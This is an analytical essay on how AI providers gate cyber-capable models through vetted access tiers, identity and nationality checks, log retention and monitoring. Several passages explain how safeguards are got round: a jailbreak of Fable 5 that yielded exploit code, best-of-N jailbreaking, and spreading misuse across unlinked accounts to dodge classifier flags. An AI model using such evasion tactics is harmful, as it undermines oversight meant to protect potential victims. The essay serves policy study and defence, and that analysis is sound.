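| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
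| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of genuine security testing | The same checks, plus authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
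| US government role | None stated | None stated | Joint review of every applicant |

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request that states a malicious purpose.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on who is applying. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one must show that it has existed for at least a year, publishes information about its testing services and employs at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also supply a recent work order, test report or client reference. A company's own team must name its leader, show that the company has a serious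 security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

Members of Glasswing move into the Specialized tier without a new review for the models they already use. Anthropic chose them because their software is important, but other applicants must show that they are authorised to attack critical systems. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most companies that defend such infrastructure to need only Defense Access.

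Each tier also has security requirements, and those for Defense Access become stricter on 15 December 2026. Its users currently need any form of multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. From that date they will need a form that resists phishing, such as a physical key that a fake login page cannot capture. Anthropic will also stop accepting long-lived API keys, which programs use in place of a password. These keys can currently last up to seven days, and anyone who copies one can use it. Organisations in the two higher tiers must already have phishing-resistant authentication, run background checks and control the devices their testers use.

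### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 and announced a large expansion in April, a week after Glasswing began. It aimed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It said it would rely on clear criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then admitting only about 40 organisations.

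The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Organisations can apply for either tier, but individuals can apply only for Blue. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid account, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to meet these requirements, two and a half months before Anthropic's similar deadline.

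Blue reduces refusals on several older or smaller models for tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red covers penetration testing and writing exploits. It reduces refusals on OpenAI's strongest general models and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model adapted for security work. Access to the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. OpenAI keeps the looser setting off by default, so a tester's everyday work stays under the normal safeguards. An administrator has to enable the setting for particular people or projects, and it must also be turned on for the request itself.

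The contrast that Axios drew in April has partly reversed. A lone researcher can now apply to Anthropic for its most capable security models with some safeguards lifted. Only businesses with Red approval get reduced refusals on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into the British test network in all 12 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was already reserving the first Astra model's most advanced security features for a small group of testers. Once its models became dangerous enough, OpenAI began deciding who gets the strongest tools, though it takes applications instead of inviting users.

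### Honest professionals who lose out

A programme like this can fail honest people if a classifier blocks them before they have heard of the programme, if a reviewer turns them down or keeps them waiting, or if the model keeps refusing their requests after they are approved.

In September, Claude Opus 5.5 broke off an answer mid-session to Sebastian van de Meer, a German researcher who reports security holes to the people affected, and a weaker model took over. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) says he had not been planning anything offensive, and that the same thing had happened several times while he was tracking down a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. One possible reason is that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can set one off with text he didn't write. He applied for verification the same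 day, showing his photo ID and offering his blog and public profiles as evidence. He still thinks the block is right, and would have worried more without one.

This account comes from one person with a long public record of security work, and it predates the October changes. A young researcher with no such record would have more trouble.

Delay can matter as much as refusal. Two days is a long wait for a company that has just discovered an intruder and wants help removing them, so the company needs to have applied before the attack. Red Team Access reviews have a two-week target, and Anthropic warns that high demand is currently making them take longer. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it in the meantime.

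Penetration testing firms mostly test other people's systems, but by default Anthropic's approval covers only work on a firm's own. They need a second approval for each service they sell, which takes about another week and which they can request only after getting the first. Even if Anthropic meets its target times for both approvals, a new applicant waits about three weeks before using the model on a paying job. OpenAI also forbids customers to pass on their access, but it lets approved users test any system they have explicit permission to test.

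Freelancers may not qualify for Red Team Access. They can apply as individuals for Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real but not developing attack tools. Red Team Access requires a registered business with an API or enterprise account. A one-person firm can't employ two certified testers, so it would need one of the credentials that Anthropic asks of established firms. A recent CVE credit in the firm's name would be enough, but many competent testers have none because they find flaws in their clients' private systems.

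Approval does not end the refusals either. Anthropic tells approved users to expect some blocks even on work that their tier permits.

### Approved users who do harm

The opposite mistake is to approve an attacker, or a firm whose staff or logins an attacker later uses.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied the risks of letting outside evaluators examine AI models. After consulting 39 experts, they listed seven kinds of risk, including compromised credentials and access that persists. Their recommended principles include giving people no more access than they need, limiting how long it lasts and assuming that some accounts will be breached. Evaluators may see a model's inner workings, but stolen logins and forgotten accounts are just as much a problem with security customers.

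Anthropic follows the first principle fairly closely. It caps the number of users in the higher tiers, and a firm can add only members of the team named in its application. If a firm exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Time limits are weaker. Anthropic's help page gives no expiry date for approvals, so much depends on administrators remembering to remove people who have left.

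Anthropic can enforce some of the security requirements itself, for instance by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. For others, such as background checks, it relies on what the firm reports. That is reasonable for a programme that wants to admit many firms, but it would not stop a hostile government. The requirements for small firms include a year of registration and two certified testers. They would deter a petty criminal, but an intelligence service could set up a front company that meets them all.

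Even a very low rate of misuse can produce several attackers a year when many people have access. Suppose Anthropic approved 1,000 organisations for Red Team Access and each filled its 75 places, for a total of 75,000 people. If one in 10,000 turned dishonest or lost control of their account each year, seven or eight attackers a year would have a model that writes exploits on request.

Both companies therefore keep monitoring the users they have approved. Anthropic requires most members to let it store their data so that it can spot misuse, and by default it wants people to be able to review what its software flags. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) says professionals accept closer surveillance in exchange for a model without its filters, though some filters remain.

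Monitoring also helps detect unauthorised tests, which the application cannot rule out. Anthropic checks that a firm does genuine testing and asks in-house teams to confirm that every test is authorised, but it does not check each job. A tester with permission to break into one company could use the same account against another, and the requests might look the same. A sudden change of target or working hours would at least give a reviewer a reason to ask questions. The reviewer would have to act quickly, since GPT-6.2 Astra finished its fastest attack on the test network in just over five hours.

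Outsiders cannot estimate what share of honest testers a real credential check refuses, or what share of attackers it admits, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people have applied, how many it approved or how many it later removed. OpenAI's "thousands" of individuals was a target, and Anthropic has given only rough membership figures for Glasswing. Even full counts of approvals and refusals would not be enough to calculate these shares, because a company seldom learns whether someone it refused was honest. It could, however, report how many refused applicants succeeded on a second attempt and how many approved accounts it suspended for misuse.

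### The company's discretion

Both companies keep wide discretion over who gets access. Anthropic considers what work an organisation does, who its final customers are and whether Anthropic can confirm its identity. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security vendor can show more easily than a two-person consultancy.

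Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs some such power because it cannot hold a hearing during an attack. But a security firm's legitimate requests look like an attacker's, so Anthropic could well withdraw access by mistake. A small firm may then lose a contract, while a large one can switch to another supplier or use its own specialists.

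A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Reapplying helps if the problem was a missing certificate, but less if Anthropic misjudged the firm, because Anthropic also reviews the new application.

The size of these losses affects whether screening is worthwhile. The earlier comparison assumed a loss of $2,000 for each wrongly refused professional, which made screening cheaper than monitoring once the harm per attacker exceeded about $32,000. If the professional loses a $20,000 contract instead, that threshold rises to about $310,000. A serious break-in at a large company can easily do more damage than that, but many smaller attacks do less.

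Foreign applicants face an additional difficulty because Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates, and the risk that someone will divert its access to other uses or compel it to hand the access over. These concerns are sensible if a government can order local companies to help its spies. But even a firm with good evidence can do nothing about its government, and Anthropic's help page does not name the countries that count against an applicant.

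The Specialized tier has stricter vetting, with Anthropic reviewing every applicant in collaboration with the US government. A European grid operator's security testers must therefore accept a foreign government's involvement in the decision, and Anthropic does not say whether that government can veto an application. Being outside the United States does not disqualify an applicant, since Glasswing has foreign members, and Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad.

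### The case for tiers and the objections

Tiered access lets a provider permit exploit writing for some users without permitting it for everyone. The provider can require little vetting for malware analysis and extensive vetting for attacks on a power grid.

Tiers also give the provider better penalties. An approved firm has spent weeks on its application and may depend on access for its business, so it has much more to lose than an ordinary user. The provider can also move a careless firm down a tier and reserve expulsion for serious abuse. These penalties should deter honest firms from being careless, but they probably won't deter a front company, which expects to be caught eventually.

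Supporters can also point to the flaws defenders have found. Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. But an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws until they are repaired, and Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching them. In October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

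Vetted access may give defenders only a short head start. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If that happens, attackers will have no reason to forge an application. Vetting would then mainly inconvenience honest people, and the case for loosening it would be much stronger.

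Another objection is that access tiers favour organisations that are already well defended. Large companies have the certificates, staff and patience to apply, while a small town's waterworks may not employ any security specialists. Both providers have tried to compensate. Anthropic offers free scans to open-source projects, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes a fund that prioritises utilities, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Such organisations would probably find a finished patch more useful than a model that writes exploits, and supplying a patch requires much less vetting.

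For now, access tiers seem better than a single setting for everyone, because an ordinary criminal would struggle to get approval for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. OpenAI's program gives approved users looser safeguards on a model that, with its safeguards off, broke into a hardened test network for the price of a hotel room. Tiers are less useful against hostile states, which can pass the check. Their value would be easier to judge if the companies published how many people they turn away.

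## Identity and nationality checks on AI users

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some ordinary Claude users for identity documents, in addition to questioning security firms that apply for special access.

### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 8 July, describes the data the company collects in these checks. It covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The policy is vague about who will face a check. It mentions only "certain circumstances", according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

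Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a narrower account from a spokesperson in June, who said the requirement applied only to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal.

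As in the Cyber Verification Program, users show a government photo ID and sometimes take a live selfie, and organisations add their registration details. Scans, digital licences and student cards are not accepted. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets how long Persona keeps them. It can also view them, for instance when it reviews an appeal, but says it does not copy them.

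The Miami Herald notes that Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when Persona deletes the documents. Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes an earlier incident in which about 2,500 Persona files were found at an accessible server address. Users cannot change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password, and the earlier calculation of $5 per check did not include that risk.

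### A flag first and a passport second

A provider can monitor use first and check only the users it flags, which is far cheaper than checking everyone. Suppose again that one user in 100,000 intends misuse, and that monitoring flags half of these people and one honest user in 1,000. Among 100,000 users, it flags about 100 honest people and an average of 0.5 misusers. Checking them costs about $500, compared with $500,000 for checking everyone, and about one in 200 of those checked is a misuser. But monitoring misses half the misusers, and the others have already started misusing the AI before they are checked.

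A passport also may not resolve the concern that got a user flagged. Identity documents can help if Anthropic suspects that one person is running fifty accounts, or that a user is a child. But if the user asked for help breaking into a network, the concern is whether the network's owner agreed, and none of the documents Anthropic lists can show that.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, about 3%. These figures cover bans of every kind, and Anthropic does not explain the rise. They don't show what share of all bans were mistaken, because spammers with disposable accounts seldom appeal and some honest users probably give up.

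OpenAI has used identity checks for other purposes. In April 2025 it introduced verification for organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API. A representative had to show a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In January 2026 it began rolling out software in ChatGPT that estimates whether a user is under 18, from signals such as the age of the account and the hours it is active. Users classified as minors get a more restricted version, and a misclassified adult can lift the restrictions by verifying their age through Persona. Here too monitoring comes before the check, but in this case a document can prove what is being checked, the user's age.

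### The order of 12 June

Documents can also prove nationality, and in June 2026 the US government tried to use nationality to decide who could use Anthropic's best models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

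Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

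The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested weaker models on the same tasks, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

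Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations, after evaluating "diversion risks" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), meaning the risk that the model would reach the wrong people. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on the list. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide had the model back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5.

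By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government early access to future models and quick warning of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). Anthropic's account of the settlement includes no requirement to check users' nationality. The new classifier assesses requests, and its main drawback is that it interrupts harmless coding work more often, whatever the user's nationality.

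### What nationality reveals about a user

A rule based on a category works well only if misusers are much more common inside the category than outside it. Suppose that 75% of a provider's honest users and 90% of its misusers are foreign. Barring foreigners would then block misusers at only 1.2 times the rate of honest users, compared with 18 times for the credential check in the earlier example. If losing access costs each honest user $200 and one user in 100,000 is a misuser, the ban is worthwhile only if the average misuser would do more than about $17 million of damage.

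This assumes that the nationality bar works, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or steal an American's account. The order also did nothing about criminals with US passports, and it excluded legitimate users such as a Canadian hospital's security team.

There is a reasonable argument for treating some foreigners differently based on where they live, rather than their nationality. Punishment deters only people whom a court can reach, and an American court can do little to a hacker in a country that won't extradite him, so Shavell's theory favours prevention in such cases. But a Russian living in New Zealand can be arrested by New Zealand's police. Governments and companies may still prefer to check nationality because a passport is harder to fake than a location, which anyone can disguise with a virtual private network (VPN). The order covered anyone who was neither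 an American citizen nor a lawful resident, not just people from hostile countries.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But a person who sends Claude a question never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work, and the essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat an answer as a release of the technology. It also notes that the letter applied to the whole world a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. In July the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to (S&P Global, 2026).

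A lasting rule of this kind would also reach far beyond Anthropic's accounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might have to control every internal tool and software agent that passes prompts to a restricted model, in case a foreign employee is using one. A New York bank with staff from forty countries, for example, would in effect have to check nationality inside its internal systems.

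Foreign governments also learned that their companies could lose an American model overnight. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that such restrictions encourage countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, and cites Singapore, whose national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. That shift weakens screening in the long run, but the effect is hard to measure because many of these countries already wanted their own models before June.

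### The complaints from Russian passport holders

In October a similar dispute arose over Anthropic's own checks. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram from people who said they lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Others wrote from Georgia and Armenia. One of them published a message, apparently from Anthropic, which said that its systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them, but gave no details of what he had done.

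Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed that the passports caused the bans. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that they did, and the message from Georgia is unauthenticated. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its report. Anthropic's published policy restricts where people use Claude and does not mention citizenship. Russia and China are not on the list of supported countries. A separate Anthropic rule excludes companies more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate.

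Some of the bans may therefore have been for "account creation from an unsupported location", which Anthropic listed in June among the reasons it might ban someone after verification. That rule would cover a Russian who opened an account in Moscow and then moved to Tbilisi. It would also cover people still in Russia. Anthropic began blocking their accounts on 1 October, including that of a senior manager at Yandex, the Russian technology company, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). This explanation fits the man in New Zealand less well, unless he left something out.

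Chinese users report mixed results, which is evidence against a blanket ban on Chinese passport holders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes one user who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, and others who kept their accounts. People who pass rarely post about it, so the complaints cannot show how often holders of any given passport are banned. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing results by nationality, but by mid-November it had not even released the total number of checks.

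If Anthropic treats a Russian passport as evidence that someone is in Russia, it will make many mistakes, because hundreds of thousands of Russians have emigrated since 2022. A residence permit or a local phone contract would be better evidence of where someone lives. Honest users who are banned without an explanation also can't know which document would help.

### What banks have learned

Banks have combined identity checks with monitoring for decades. An American bank must obtain each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. It must also understand roughly what the customer does, so that it can recognize unusual activity later. If a florist who usually takes in $10,000 a month receives $300,000 from abroad, the bank's software raises an alert and an employee looks into it. If the employee can't find an innocent explanation,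 the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Treasury, normally within 30 days, and is not allowed to tell the florist.

Financial crime compliance is expensive and recovers little money. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, put its worldwide cost at $206 billion in 2023. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that the authorities seized perhaps 0.2% of laundered money. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, calculated that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals.

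Seizures are a poor measure of success, however, because they leave out the criminals who gave up or had to use slower and riskier methods, and the cases that police solved with bank records. There is no convincing estimate of how much crime the rules prevent. Pol's figures justify scepticism about copying the whole system, but they do not show that it achieves nothing.

Banks' false alarms are a more direct warning for AI companies. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, 19 institutions reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in a year and filing about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19, they reviewed about 600 alerts for every report that law enforcement followed up on.

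Reports of child sexual abuse material work better for AI companies, because the material is illegal regardless of who uploads it or why. American law requires online services to report any they find to a national clearing house. Anthropic sent it 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from software that compares uploaded files with known illegal images. A request to scan a network can be legal, so a report about one could easily prove as innocent as the florist's deposit.

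Bank checks also exclude honest people. In the World Bank's 2017 Findex survey, about a fifth of adults without an account said they lacked the necessary documents, though anti-money-laundering rules were not the only reason banks asked for them. Banks also drop whole groups of customers, a practice called "de-risking". The US Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy listed money transmitters and charities that work abroad among those most affected. A bank risks a large fine for serving a criminal but usually faces no penalty for refusing honest customers, so it may find refusal cheaper than investigation. An AI company under pressure from the US government has a similar incentive to refuse users with Russian passports, whether or not it has done so.

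Firms that are supposed to check customers' identities don't always do so. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for others. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. A criminal needs only one such firm. Identity checks on AI users have the same weakness, because a misuser needs only one provider with lax checks.

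### Know your customer for cloud computing

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed applying the banking model to companies that rent out computing power. The checks would target people training powerful models rather than those chatting with them. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare ordinary customers, and cloud providers would verify clients above it, keep records and report high-risk clients. The scheme would also close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips they could not buy. Cutting off rented computing power is also easier than taking back chips, because the provider can do it at any time.

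In January 2021 President Trump had already ordered the Commerce Department to write identification rules for foreign customers of American cloud services. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreigners who trained large models that could aid cyberattacks, and Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule. This removed the legal basis for the reporting duty but left Trump's 2021 order in place. In May 2025 his administration also dropped a Biden-era rule that would have placed export controls on the weights of advanced models.

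The government therefore had no tested procedure for checking foreign users when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. Egan and Heim's threshold would not have supplied one, because misusing a finished model takes very little computing power. But their scheme would have limited checks to a small number of large customers, while the June order in effect required a check on everyone who used Fable 5.

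### What a name adds

An identity check makes someone who misuses AI easier to trace. If knowing a burglar's real name raises his chance of being caught from 10% to 40%, the penalty needed to deter him falls from $200,000 to $50,000. The check helps less if he lives where the police won't act, or if he bought someone else's identity documents to pass it.

The check also makes it expensive to open many accounts. If a usable stolen identity costs $100, someone who wants 1,000 accounts, perhaps to send spam or to copy a model by sending it a huge number of queries, must spend $100,000. The burglar needs only one account and spends $100. Identity checks should therefore reduce bulk abuse much more than single serious crimes, and OpenAI's limit of one organisation per ID every 90 days suits that purpose.

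Identity checks also make bans last longer if the company can recognise a banned person who comes back. To do that, it has to keep a record such as a document number or a template of the face. If it deletes everything immediately, as privacy advocates would prefer, a banned user can return with the same passport. Storing a scrambled version of the document number would reduce the risk from a leak, but a user with two passports could return with the other one.

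Identity and nationality checks don't show what a person intends. Most people who commit a first crime have valid papers and no record, and many honest users have weak papers or the wrong nationality. A verified name is most useful as a baseline for monitoring later use and as a deterrent, since it gives criminals reason to expect that the police will find them. A provider that decides on documents alone will ban some people because of where they were born and admit some criminals whose papers are in order.

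## Keeping records of use and what it costs in privacy

A provider can monitor an account over time only if it keeps records of the account's activity. Until June 2026, Anthropic let some business customers opt out of such records through zero data retention. It ended that option for its strongest models on 9 June, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Businesses that wanted either model had to let Anthropic store their data for 30 days.

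The rule applies wherever Anthropic offers the model, including the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, or for businesses that use weaker models. OpenAI also keeps logs of business traffic for up to 30 days by default, so Anthropic's rule was unusual only in ending the exemption.

### What Anthropic keeps and who may read it

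Anthropic stores the full text of prompts and answers, and software scans it for signs of harm. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that employees cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled procedure, for example after the software flags it. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

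Anthropic automatically deletes the text of a conversation after 30 days, unless the software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that Anthropic's general policy allows it to hold flagged content for up to two years. A false alarm can therefore reduce an honest user's privacy in two ways, because a stranger may read the conversation and Anthropic may keep it about 24 times as long.

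### What a single exchange doesn't show

Real-time classifiers still checked each exchange for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic stores text because some misuse is visible only across many exchanges. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question alone could come from a network administrator.

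Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 87%. A reviewer who saw all 200 together would recognise the attack immediately.

Suppose that a classifier has a 5% chance of flagging each of the burglar's sessions, and that he needs 30 sessions to rob the freight company. If he works from one account, the chance of at least one flag is

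1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 79%

If the provider closes the account at the first flag, he completes about 15 sessions on average. If he instead spreads the work over 30 accounts that the provider can't connect, the chance of at least one flag is still 79%, but each flag removes only one account. He loses an average of 1.5 accounts, opens one or two more and finishes the work.

Linking one person's accounts is therefore as useful as a better classifier. A provider can link them by payment card, internet address or identity document. Stored text can also help, because the accounts may contain the same target, code or odd phrasing.

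The 79% figure assumes that the classifier is equally likely to flag the burglar in each session, whatever happened in the others. If he has found a wording that reliably fools it, 30 sessions may be no more likely to catch him than one. Adding up flags across sessions also catches more honest users. If a classifier wrongly flags one honest session in 1,000, about 3% of honest users will have at least one flag after 30 sessions. Waiting for a second flag reduces the share of honest users caught to about one in 2,300, but it also lowers the chance of catching the burglar from 79% to 45%.

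A provider could do all of this arithmetic without keeping anyone's conversations, by deleting the text immediately and storing only a note that an account had set off a classifier. But it needs the text when each of a misuser's sessions looks so ordinary that the account collects no more flags than anyone else's, as in Houze's example. It also needs the text to find out who has already used a new technique it learns of.

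The case for exactly 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't show why that should be 30 days. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the British test network took just over five hours, so a few days of logs would cover many attacks by AI agents. Longer storage helps against people who work slowly, and when a victim discovers the break-in weeks later. Few people would wait more than a month between sessions, but the logs would never hold two sessions at once from someone who did.

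### Why banks, law firms and hospitals objected

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and wrote in an August risk report that the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it promised to keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models.

Banks and other regulated firms told Anthropic that they understood the security argument but still found the models difficult to use. A firm that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that many of these firms must follow strict rules on who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports.

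A law firm must keep its clients' papers confidential, even from a careful reviewer at a technology company. An American hospital needs a special contract with any supplier that handles patient records, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* refers such customers to separate rules on which configurations they may use. For all these organisations, a promise that Anthropic won't train on their data is less useful than a promise that it doesn't have the data.

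The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the questions are secret. Securosis, a security research firm, criticised Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which had promised customers that model developers would never see their data. In June, customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 there. Amazon said the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said it would stay in Amazon's environment. According to AWS's later *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores the text for Fable 5 and 5.1 and does not share it with the developer, but Amazon staff may review what the software flags.

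It is unclear how many customers stayed away. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says only "many businesses". The objections were serious enough that Anthropic announced an alternative within three months.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. The aim was to keep the 30 days of records but leave them with the customer. With all its options switched on, the system works like this:

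1. An employee or a software agent sends a request and the model answers. The real-time classifiers check the exchange as usual.
2. The text goes into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with a key that the customer controls. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
3. Monitoring software analyses a rolling window of this traffic, so that new exchanges enter the analysis as the oldest drop out. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen login details.
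4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects it.
5. The team looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Amazon and Google run the monitoring for customers who use Claude through Bedrock or Google's cloud. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay for the storage.

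The design keeps people at Anthropic from reading the text, but its software must still decrypt the text to search it for patterns. Customers must therefore trust that the software reports only what Anthropic says it does. As of September, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design.

The rollout of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) has barely begun. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the first customers received EFS on 23 November. By 25 November it was in public beta on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, and it was due to follow on Microsoft's. Anthropic has not said how many customers use it.

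In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention, though only for their own internal business. On Bedrock, this arrangement ends on 31 December. Anthropic said publicly in August that retention was "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests, yet since September it has waived retention for some of its largest customers. It may have judged that banks are unlikely attackers, and it can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. But a thief with a bank's login details could currently use the models without leaving a log to analyse.

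### When the customer reviews its own alerts

A customer is in some ways a better reviewer than Anthropic. As noted earlier, the provider doesn't know whether a network's owner has agreed to a penetration test. But if a bank's own testers set off an alert, the bank's security team can check with a phone call.

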